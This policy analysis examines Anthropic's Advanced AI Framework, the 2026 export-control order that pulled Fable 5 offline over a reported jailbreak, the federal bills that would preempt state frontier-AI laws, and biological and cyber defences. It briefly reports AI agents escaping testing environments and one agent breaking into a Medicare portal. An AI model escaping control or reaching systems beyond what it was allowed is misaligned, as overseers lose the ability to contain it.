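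The New York Times called the order "unusually expansive", according to DW. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and that the EU lost it within days. As written, the order also applied to the British testers who were looking for weaknesses in Fable's safeguards.

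### The legal basis

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department tell a particular company that it needs a license, if there is an unacceptable risk that its product will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The department had sent companies such letters about chips, but it had never treated an AI model itself as the controlled item.

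Both grounds are open to challenge. The department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export, and customers use Fable 5 remotely. A bill then before Congress would have given the department power over remote access, which suggests the department didn't already have that power. The regulation is also aimed at the intelligence services of particular countries, whereas the order applied to every foreigner, including Canadians. Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

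Anthropic never tested this in court. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) observes that the company chose to negotiate, and suggests that other businesses may also get faster results that way. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company called Legion with staff in Canada, sued on the grounds that the order exceeded the government's authority, but the Commerce Department withdrew the order days later.

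### Eighteen days of negotiation

Anthropic objected on the evening of the shutdown. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the letter gave no specific details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. Anthropic had seen what it believed was the underlying report and thought the flaws were minor. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. Anthropic argued that no developer can make a model completely proof against jailbreaks, so applying the same standard to everyone would stop all new frontier releases.

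Anthropic supported its narrow point with later tests, reporting that much weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with Amazon's report. Neither is independent evidence, because Anthropic ran the tests and gave Moussouris the report, but a rival or a government laboratory could easily repeat the tests.

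On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick 12 questions, which appear in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what the factual basis was for the military intelligence risk, when officials had first raised their concerns with Anthropic, and whether the department had tested other companies' models against the same standard. They also asked what would restore access, who would decide, and whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act sets out for emerging technologies. They requested answers by June 26.

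On that day, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the number at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 stayed offline. The version with fewer safeguards came back first, which makes sense because officials could vet a hundred organizations but not the general public.

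Lutnick withdrew the license requirement for both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, although it also blocked ordinary coding requests more often. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, reviewed the safeguards before the department lifted the controls, according to Tom's Hardware.

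Anthropic also made several promises, which it presented as its own commitments rather than as conditions of the withdrawal:

- It would give the government early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, for testing before a broad release.
- It would quickly tell officials about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It would supply staff and computing power for joint research.
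- It would work toward a shared, voluntary security standard for the industry.

Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. A jailbreak's rating would depend on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work the attacker still has to do, and how easily others could find the method. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's discovery would score very low on the first factor. If an agreed scale had been in place on June 11, it might have prevented the dispute, or at least given both sides specific criteria to argue about.

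### The order beside the framework

| | The June 12 order | The Advanced AI Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Existing export control law | A new law with four defined violations |
| Evidence disclosed | No specifics in the letter | Public system cards, risk reports and outside reviews |
| Independent evaluation | A report from Amazon, an investor | A review by an evaluator with no financial interest |
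| Notice | 90 minutes, by Anthropic's account | No period specified |
| Equal treatment | One company's models | The same standards for equally capable models |
| Court review | Only if someone sued afterwards | Before a remedy or soon after it, depending on the version |
| Remedy | A license for every foreign user | Fines, a ban on further deployments or, in extreme cases, limits on existing models |

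Limited discretion would have changed the outcome most, because the Agency could have acted on a danger only if Anthropic or its independent evaluator had found it. Anthropic had found none, and Amazon could not have been the evaluator because it had invested at least $13 billion in the company. The British testers were better suited to that role, but they had reported a partial bypass, not a significant risk of catastrophe. The Agency would therefore have had no violation to act on, even if Amazon had found a universal jailbreak.

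Requiring the Agency to go to court first would also have helped. Anthropic could have run Amazon's tests on weaker models over the weekend and shown a judge the results. The judge might still have granted a temporary order, given what the underlying model can do, but the government would have had to explain why it was acting against Fable 5 and not GPT-5.5.

One official did answer that question, telling Axios that no other model on the market reached the level of Mythos. The framework's equal treatment rule applies to models "of equivalent capabilities". If that means comparing the underlying models, Fable 5 had no equal and the government could single it out, but Fable 5 had plenty of equals if it means comparing what the bypass unlocked with what other models already offered. Anthropic does not specify which comparison counts, and a bill would have to.

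Though Anthropic complained that Lutnick's letter lacked details, its own framework sets no notice period and doesn't require the Agency to show the developer its evidence before acting. A court case would bring out that evidence, but a provisional order could arrive as suddenly as the letter did.

The exception for imminent risk might have allowed the same order, depending on which safeguards Congress adopted with it. If Congress had included limited discretion, the government would still have needed one of the listed violations, and it had none. Otherwise, officials could have called the risk imminent, ordered a shutdown that evening and defended it to a judge later. Anthropic doesn't specify how long a provisional order could last. If the limit were 60 days, the June order would have begun and ended before any judge had to rule. A one-week limit would have brought the government into court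 by June 19. Congress could also require the government to give the developer its evidence on the first day.

### The administration's case

The government was dealing with what Anthropic itself described as the strongest hacking model then on the market. A company that both the government and Anthropic trusted had reported a way to bypass the safeguards. Officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pause access, and Anthropic argued that the problem was minor. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and that the government would never have issued the order if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

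Amazon's report was not the only reason for the order. Semafor reported that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the bypass, though it was unclear what evidence they had. Anthropic said the White House never raised Chinese access with it. The Washington Post reported that Anthropic had added about 50 organizations to a list of 111 that the government had approved for Mythos. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it had quickly cut off a telecommunications firm's access when asked. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 went on sale.

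The order is defensible as a weekend precaution. Officials could not be sure how far the bypass went, and Anthropic can recover lost sales more easily than a hospital can recover from a successful attack. The remaining two weeks are much harder to defend. CAISI is part of Lutnick's department and could have checked within days whether weaker models gave the same answers. According to Anthropic, CAISI agreed after testing the old and new safeguards that both were extraordinarily strong. Restricting foreigners was also a poor response to a jailbreak, because a jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal.

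### Whether Anthropic invited it

The charge is easy to make because of the timing. Amodei had called for legal authority to block deployments only days before Anthropic protested against a blocked deployment. Anthropic had also spent two months warning publicly about the dangers of this class of model. White House officials took those warnings seriously, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026).

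The charge is fair about Anthropic's warnings but not about its proposals. Anthropic had argued that Mythos-class models were safe for the public only behind strong safeguards, so it had little reason to be surprised when a reported hole in those safeguards alarmed people. But the June 10 proposals probably made no difference, since the security agency already wanted controls and Amazon's report prompted officials to act. Anthropic had also asked for a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", so its support for oversight was not consent to an order issued without such a process.

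### Misuse of the power, and the need for a statute

A more serious worry is that officials will misuse such a power no matter how carefully Congress writes the law. The administration was already fighting Anthropic over military uses of its models, and Sacks had accused the company of fear-mongering. Dean Ball, who briefly worked in the administration, could not tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. OpenAI had no such dispute but also limited the release of GPT-5.6 that month at the government's request, which gives his denial some support.

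But the worry applies whatever the motive was. The 2018 act already had procedures, and members of Congress had to ask whether the Commerce Department had followed them. Anthropic seemed to have a good case but didn't sue, perhaps because it was preparing a share sale and would need the government's goodwill for its next model. A right to challenge an order does little for a company in that position. This is a reason to prefer the version of the framework in which the Agency must sue first, since that protection doesn't depend on the developer being willing to take the government to court.

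Anthropic concluded that Congress should write the rules into law and apply them equally to all frontier developers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* similarly argues that unless the government considers broader AI safety rules, the Commerce Department may have no option except private, one-off orders that leave the public guessing about the threat. The government was already moving toward case-by-case control in June. The June 2 executive order had ruled out mandatory licensing, but an official told Axios that any future Mythos-level model would have to go through the administration. Developers had no published test for that level and no deadline for an answer.

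A new statute alone would not prevent another such order. Nothing in the framework's enforcement provisions would stop the Commerce Department from using export law instead, so an administration that found the new procedure too slow could send another letter like Lutnick's. It might find this easier the second time, because Anthropic has changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect users' nationality, and might be able to cut off foreigners while leaving American customers connected. Congress would have to require the government to use the new procedure whenever it wants to withdraw a model from general use, and reserve export controls for cases such as the transfer of weights to a foreign military.

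## State laws, Congress and the limits on federal preemption

A new federal statute could also preempt, or displace, the state laws that already regulate frontier developers. Under the US Constitution, federal law overrides conflicting state law, and Congress can bar states from regulating a subject at all. When Anthropic published its framework, a draft House bill would have preempted some state AI laws for three years, and the company set out the conditions under which it would accept preemption.

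### The clause, step by step

Anthropic argues that Congress should not preempt state law unless it enacts a federal regime that "meets or exceeds the strongest measures" in the framework for catastrophic risks. Until then, the states would keep full authority to legislate.

This condition is hard to apply because the framework includes several alternative ways to block a model. A law that makes the Agency sue first would follow the framework without being its strongest version. Anthropic's companion summary uses the looser wording "at least as strong as the framework". The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October would probably not meet either wording, since it would let a judge block a model only over an imminent risk. The condition is also only advice. If Congress preempted the states with a weak law, no court would strike it down for being weak. Congress could, however, write the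 rest of the clause into a statute.

Even a strong federal law would displace state law only for the functions that Congress expressly takes over, such as catastrophic-risk testing, the licensing of evaluators and closely related reporting. If Congress took over testing and incident reporting but did not address whistleblowers, New York's deadline for incident reports would no longer apply, while California's whistleblower protections and any state's law on chatbots for children would remain in force. Courts sometimes infer that Congress has regulated a field so thoroughly that it left the states no room, but Anthropic's clause rules out that inference.

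If it were unclear whether federal law preempted a state law, the state law would stand. For example, New York and Illinois require large developers to file information about their ownership with state agencies. It is debatable whether that requirement is "closely related" to federal reporting on catastrophic risk, so it would probably survive.

Finally, complying with the federal rules would not protect a developer from liability under state law. If criminals used Kestrel, a model made by the hypothetical developer Alder, to shut down a hospital in Ohio, the hospital could still sue Alder there for negligence. Alder could presumably tell the jury that Kestrel had passed its federal evaluation, but passing would not by itself defeat the claim.

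Courts may give the states less than this clause provides. The federal car safety law has a similar provision, under which meeting a federal standard does not exempt a carmaker from common-law liability. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court nevertheless ruled against a driver who had sued over a missing airbag, because the claim conflicted with federal regulators' aim of letting manufacturers choose among restraints. To avoid that result, a bill would have to specify that state claims survive even when they conflict with the Agency's aims.

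### The case for one national rule

Members of Congress from both parties want a single standard. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, wants uniform rules "instead of a fifty-state patchwork", according to Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, made preventing a patchwork a pillar of his AI plan, according to Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025). Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, argued for one federal rulebook in *America Needs One Rulebook for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Her draft bill, however, would explicitly let states enact stronger protections, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

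So far, three states have laws on frontier AI: California, New York and Illinois. They have copied much of their law from one another. If a developer discovered a reportable incident on March 1, 2027, it would normally have until March 4 to tell New York and Illinois and until March 16 to tell California. Sending all three reports by March 4 would be a minor inconvenience for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) suggests that the three laws could become a national standard in practice.

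The complaint will become stronger if more states pass their own laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. If five states had different audit rules, duplicate work could tie up much of the small supply of qualified evaluators. Anthropic's clause would let Congress prevent that by taking over the regulation of audits. But unless Congress also took over regulation of the security of model weights, each state could still write its own rules on it.

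Other supporters of a national rule care more about who is competent to regulate than about paperwork. In a legislative framework published in March 2026, the White House argued that states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists resources that the federal government has and private companies lack, including classified intelligence, secure computing, and expertise in defending against biological and nuclear weapons.

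State governments mostly lack these things too, which is a good reason for federal scientists to test whether a model can help someone make a virus. But California doesn't need classified knowledge to make a company publish its safety plans, so this is a poor reason to stop it from doing so. It is also a stronger argument for federal action than for removing state laws before Congress has replaced them.

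### What the states already require

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July, both take effect on January 1, 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the three laws, which differ mostly in their deadlines, penalties and audits.

| | Advanced AI Framework | California | New York | Illinois |
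|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Other public reports | System cards for riskier models and a risk report every six months | A report on each new or substantially modified model | Much the same as California | Much the same as California |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
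| Penalties | Rise with global revenue, no amount given | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | Up to $3 million for later violations |
| Outside review | An independent evaluator within six months, then regularly | None | None | An annual audit from 2028 |
| Ownership filings | None | None | Yes | Yes |

Anthropic would add the twice-yearly public risk report, the security program and, most importantly, the power to block a model. California deliberately left out that power, and Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as a choice of disclosure over limits on what models can do. John Bailey, in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), defends mandated transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. His view is compatible with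 Anthropic's proposal if transparency is only a start, but it is also a reason not to write detailed tests into a statute that Congress will seldom amend.

Anthropic's proposal for independent evaluation adds less to existing state law than the company implied. Its companion summary compares the framework with the laws of California and New York, which require no outside review, but omits Illinois, whose legislature had already passed the audit bill. The Illinois law creates no system for licensing or overseeing auditors, a gap Anthropic wants to close. Without one, a developer there could look for a lenient auditor.

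Anthropic's framework would give developers 15 days to report an incident, 12 more than New York or Illinois allows. A stolen model or an agent loose on other people's computers can do a lot of harm in that time. A federal bill could require a short notice within 72 hours and a full report within 15 days, which would address the usual argument for a long deadline, that early reports are often wrong.

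### Attempts to override the states

Congress has so far refused to preempt these laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Late that year, Republicans dropped another preemption measure from the annual defense bill. Senate Majority Leader John Thune said both sides were "kind of dug in", as quoted in *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*.

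President Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered burdensome. States that kept those laws could lose some federal broadband money. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the three frontier laws stand unless a court or Congress overrides them. In August 2026, KPMG still thought some state laws might face a challenge under the order, and was unsure whether provisions that let states defer to federal rules would reduce that risk.

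The White House's March 2026 framework asked Congress to preempt state laws that impose "undue burdens" and replace them with a minimally burdensome national standard. Both the White House and Anthropic would let states keep enforcing general laws, such as those against fraud, and laws that protect children. But Anthropic wants the federal law to be demanding, and wants it in place before Congress preempts state laws.

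The administration's statements about binding rules for frontier models do not match its actions. The June 2 executive order ruled out mandatory licensing, but after the order against Fable 5, HSF Kramer asked how voluntary the government's review of new models was. By August, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), described the administration as regularly preventing releases on "unspecified criteria". ARI campaigns for state AI laws, so it has a stake in that description. Still, if it is right, preemption without a new statute would remove published state rules and leave developers with unpublished federal ones.

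### The bills in Congress

The draft bill before the House in June was the Great American AI Act, by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law that "specifically regulates" the development of an AI model. The Future of Privacy Forum thought this would affect the three frontier laws most but could also block others. A state chatbot law might survive if it governed how companies offer chatbots to the public, but not if it required changes in training. Anthropic's clause would resolve that doubt in the state's favor. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the draft the best federal attempt yet, but thought Congress should not pass it without narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

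In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised frontier bill, the FRONTIER Act. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the bill's preemption as matched to "the governance functions the Act occupies", wording very close to Anthropic's. States could not impose new obligations on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing or incident reporting. The summary names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the targets, so the preemption is aimed at existing laws too, despite the word "new".

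The bill would also give the Commerce Secretary a stronger power to block models than the one Anthropic proposes. The Secretary could suspend a model's development, internal use or deployment, and could act on the department's own written finding of an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, longer than the 18-day dispute over Fable 5. But the Secretary would have to state the reasons for the order and the conditions for lifting it, and would bear the burden of justifying it at a hearing. The bill also makes this the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk. That would make it harder for officials to issue another letter like the June export control letter, unless they gave a different reason.

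Its incident rules are also tougher than Anthropic's. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that developers would have 72 hours to report, down from 15 days in the earlier draft. The summary lists loss of control as an incident without requiring that anyone be hurt. Under that wording, OpenAI would probably have had to report its agent's break-in at the Australian Medicare portal.

Even so, the FRONTIER Act would fail Anthropic's first condition. It covers only models above 10²⁶ operations, and it would require ongoing outside risk assessments only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending. The fines do not rise with revenue. Most violations would cost up to $1 million a day, about 0.5% of what Anthropic earned per day in the third quarter, and defying an emergency order would cost up to $10 million a day. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior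 Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* adds that whistleblowers would have no channel to report violations.

ARI's main objection is that the bill would displace state laws immediately and permanently, while the market for federally licensed auditors would take years to develop. Congress could fix this by keeping each state requirement in force until its federal counterpart is operating. Illinois's audits would then continue until licensed auditors were ready to replace them.

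It is hard to tell how much of the bill came from Anthropic. The Great American AI Act draft, released days before Anthropic's framework, already included licensed outside auditors. The power to halt a model and the narrower preemption came after the framework, but so did the Fable 5 order and the escape of OpenAI's agents, which may have prompted them instead. Representative Erin Houchin, a sponsor, cited an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that same week. Trahan released a summary of an updated version on November 19, with the full text still to come, according to Targeted News Service.

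On the same day, two Democrats and a Republican published an outline of a rival bill, the SAFE AI Act. It would require safety frameworks, incident reports and outside checks, and would give the government emergency authority to stop dangerous models. Sara Jacobs, one of the Democrats, called it "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). A federal floor protects the states more than Anthropic's clause does, because they could pass stricter rules than even a strong federal law.

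A 2025 Senate bill from Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would go furthest on testing. It would require developers to submit their most powerful models to the Department of Energy before release, as Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reported. Developers would also have to hand over code, training data and weights on request. Anyone who deployed a model without complying would pay at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. The framework has no comparable step before release.

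In September, Thune, Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were drafting a bill, and Semafor reported a growing view in Congress that nothing else could pass before 2027. The bill would require developers to design their models to prevent catastrophes and let the government block an unsafe release, subject to challenge in federal court. It would also override state AI laws, though Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, noted that the senators had published no text and were still arguing about who would run the safety tests.

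Anthropic had helped to delay this bill over the summer. It wanted mandatory public disclosure of risks and objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing power to seek injunctions, according to a Punchbowl report relayed by Newsquawk. The demand for disclosure follows directly from the June framework. The objection is harder to reconcile with the framework, because suing for an injunction is close to the light version of the blocking power that Anthropic itself proposed. The word "ongoing" may, however, reflect a real difference between the two.

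By early December, Congress had enacted none of these bills. Any that do not pass before the new Congress begins in January will lapse. Democrats will then control both chambers, so Thune and Cruz will lose the positions from which they have led the Senate talks. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026) predicts that the midterm elections will not end the patchwork of state laws but could bring a federal standard. The New York and Illinois laws take effect first, on January 1.

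## Defences against biological and cyber attacks

The rules for developers would mainly apply to a few very large companies. Anthropic expects dangerous abilities to spread well beyond them, so it addresses the second part of the Advanced AI Framework to society at large. The Fable 5 dispute soon supported that expectation, because a much weaker Chinese model could find the same flaws.

The other reason is that surveillance systems, stockpiles and hardened infrastructure take years to build, so a government that started during an attack would not finish them in time. Many of these measures would also help against natural outbreaks and ordinary criminals, so they would be worth having even if AI stopped improving.

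The framework lists 28 measures, 13 for biology and 15 for cyber. It doesn't rank them or estimate their cost, which makes it easy for Congress to fund the popular ones and forget the rest. Mowshowitz supports nearly all of them and thinks governments should have adopted them long ago, but considers them insufficient.

### Three layers against a biological attack

A released virus spreads from person to person and evolves, so a small attack can become a large one without further action by the attacker. Anthropic therefore proposes three layers of defence. Prevention makes dangerous materials and expertise harder to get, detection reveals an outbreak early, and preparedness limits the harm.

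The main preventive measure is screening DNA orders. Laboratories routinely order custom DNA from manufacturers. Screening software compares each order with sequences from dangerous organisms, and if it finds a match, the company checks who the customer is and why they want the DNA. Anthropic would require this of every seller, and of companies that make benchtop synthesizers, machines that produce DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. The software would have to look for "known or predicted hazards". Including predicted hazards matters because AI tools can design a protein that works like a known toxin but has a different sequence, which a simple comparison might miss.

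The US has tried to get synthetic DNA orders screened by setting conditions on federal research funding, rather than by requiring sellers to screen. A 2024 White House framework told institutions with federal funding to buy only from companies that screen orders. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. Many large sellers screen voluntarily, but a customer spending private money can look for one that doesn't. Sellers also can't see what a suspicious customer has ordered from other companies. Anthropic's proposed antitrust exemptions for sharing information about threats would help sellers share those details.

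Anthropic wants "pathogen-agnostic" surveillance, which does not require knowing in advance what to look for. An ordinary test detects one chosen virus, while this approach involves reading all the genetic material in samples of sewage, for example, and watching for any sequence that keeps becoming more common.

Suppose a laboratory reads a billion genetic fragments a day, and one of them comes from an unknown virus whose infections double every five days. After 25 days, the laboratory would find about 32 such fragments a day, and the steady doubling would be suspicious even if nobody recognized the sequence. A laboratory that read ten times as many fragments would reach the same count about 17 days earlier. More sequencing therefore allows earlier detection, though each additional day of warning costs more than the last.

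The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) already tests sewage across the country for particular viruses and collects samples from arriving air travelers. The Department of Homeland Security's BioWatch program samples the air in large cities for a list of known agents. These programs provide laboratories and sampling sites to build on, but they mostly test for threats specified in advance. The country still needs routine, untargeted sequencing nationwide and a plan for how officials will act on an alarm they can't yet explain.

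Preparedness includes protective equipment that works against almost any airborne disease. Anthropic favors reusable respirators, which are tight-fitting masks with replaceable filters, for workers who keep essential services running. If 300 power plant workers each used one disposable mask per shift, they would need 45,000 masks for 150 shifts, compared with 300 reusable ones plus spare filters. The federal Strategic National Stockpile holds respirators, but it could not meet demand in 2020. Anthropic asks for factories that can quickly increase production and for stockpiles at several levels of government, but it doesn't specify how many workers to protect.

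Cleaner indoor air would protect people who aren't wearing a mask. If an infected person releases virus at a constant rate into a well-mixed room, the amount in the air eventually becomes inversely proportional to the removal rate, so going from one air change an hour to five would cut it by about 80%. Cleaner air would help less against someone breathing directly in your face. The CDC has recommended at least five air changes an hour since 2023, and engineers have published a standard for controlling infectious particles, but both are voluntary. Anthropic proposes incentives and investment for cleaner air in places such as hospitals and schools, but doesn't set its own target.

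Of these measures, a screening law should come first, because Congress could pass one without building anything. Surveillance and stockpiles need money every year, even in years without an attack.

### More flaws than people can repair

AI has sped up the discovery of software flaws, which is the first step in fixing them. After a researcher or a model finds a suspected flaw, someone has to check that it is real and report it privately. The software's maintainers then write and test a patch, and users have to install it. By convention, the finder publishes the details after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch appears, according to Anthropic's first update on Project Glasswing.

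The framework asks Congress to fund the national cybersecurity agency and other coordinating bodies to handle 10 to 100 times the current volume of disclosures, with a turnaround of under seven days. Anthropic doesn't define "turnaround". Seven days is ambitious but possible if it means checking a report and sending it to the right person, but finished patches currently take far longer.

The number of disclosed vulnerabilities is already growing fast. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, according to figures from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), cited in Greig's *Google* (2026). Even ten times the January volume would be about 50,000 a month, nearly five times the August figure. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that the year's total passed 100,000 in mid-November on one count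 and was just below that on another, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. A researcher at the security company VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI.

Repairs are not keeping up with the flaws reported to open-source projects. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records how many flaws Anthropic had reported to these projects by May, and Anthropic's dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) gives the November figures.

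| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws disclosed to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

Between those dates, Anthropic disclosed about 21 flaws a day and learned of about three patches a day. At that rate, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic reported nothing more. The true number of patches is probably higher, because maintainers don't always tell Anthropic about them, and many of the reports were recent. But Anthropic is only one company, and keeping up with its discoveries alone would take more than six times as many patches.

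VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is harsher, citing only 217 fixes for 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger. That comparison is misleading, since Anthropic had disclosed only 5,087 flaws to maintainers and its dashboard lists 629 patches. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) found that only part of the criticism holds, and noted that the ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft quietly fix in their own products. Still, the gap between findings and disclosures suggests that checking the findings is also a bottleneck.

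Passing unchecked findings to maintainers shifts the problem to them without solving it. In October, Anthropic launched a scanning service that leaves more of the checking to them. According to VulnCheck, the developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 published reports, accepted six as minor flaws and had yet to judge the other nine. Górny (2026), in *The next circle of security hell*, describes projects flooded with reports that take expertise to assess, and worries that some hurried fixes make things worse. A pilot by GitHub and Microsoft took a better approach. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, report that it reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects.

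A patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw. Google's researchers counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025, and found that the rise came mainly from attackers quickly using flaws that were already public. Faster patches could therefore leave users who are slow to install them worse off. Anthropic would make operators of critical infrastructure install patches on a binding schedule suited to their sector, since a water plant can't stop its pumps every week.

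Some flaws also need fixing more urgently than others. VulnCheck, which seems to count exploitation more broadly than Google does, puts the share of flaws that are exploited at a steady 1.4%. Nobody knows in advance exactly which flaws will be exploited, but exposure to the internet and the importance of the affected system are useful guides. A seven-day target for the most dangerous flaws would be more useful than one for all of them. Anthropic's proposed map of the most critical software components could help officials decide which flaws to include.

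### Small utilities, old equipment and shared warnings

A rural water utility may have nobody to install a patch, however quickly it arrives. Anthropic would fund engineers to work at such places, along with regional security centers and outside security services that several operators could share. They would start by listing the equipment, installing patches and taking control systems off the internet. A data diode, for example, lets a pump send readings out but physically prevents commands from coming in. Anthropic also wants a reserve of industrial hardware that takes a long time to manufacture, so that a destructive attack would not leave a town waiting months for parts.

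Some equipment is too old to patch. Vendors would have to publish end-of-support dates for products used in critical infrastructure, and government would help operators isolate and replace unsupported systems. Anthropic cites earlier replacement efforts driven by national security, probably including the removal of Huawei and ZTE equipment from rural phone networks. Congress first gave the removal program $1.9 billion, about $3 billion less than it needed, and didn't cover the shortfall until December 2024. A replacement program for water and power systems would need full funding from the start, because an operator can't safely replace half a control system.

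Companies also hesitate to share warnings if doing so might bring a lawsuit or an antitrust complaint. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share certain technical signs of an attack, but Congress let it lapse for several weeks in late 2025 and then renewed it only temporarily. Anthropic wants a legal safe harbor that also covers information about jailbreaks, defences against distillation and how developers vet customers. Its biology proposal would add protected channels for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

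The protection should cover only the act of sharing. If Alder, the invented developer, warned its rivals about a jailbreak, the warning should not create new liability, but a hospital harmed by that jailbreak should still be able to sue. Congress would also have to stop developers from using talks about vetting to agree on which customers to refuse for commercial reasons.

### What the attacks of late 2026 suggest

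An early test of these priorities came in the autumn of 2026, when the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon, 2026). Attackers were using "agentic" hacking programs, originally meant for testing defences, in which an AI model carries out many steps by itself. According to the NCSC, quoted in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), attackers paired these programs with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

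On December 5, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) warned that similar campaigns had targeted critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October. (An executive order had directed agencies to call AI "super intelligence".) Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026) reported that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had responded to "numerous" such attacks on federal, state and local bodies and infrastructure operators.

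These reports support Anthropic's reason for looking beyond the largest developers. Rules for covered developers could help cut off illegal resellers, but they could do little about an open model that a criminal already has.

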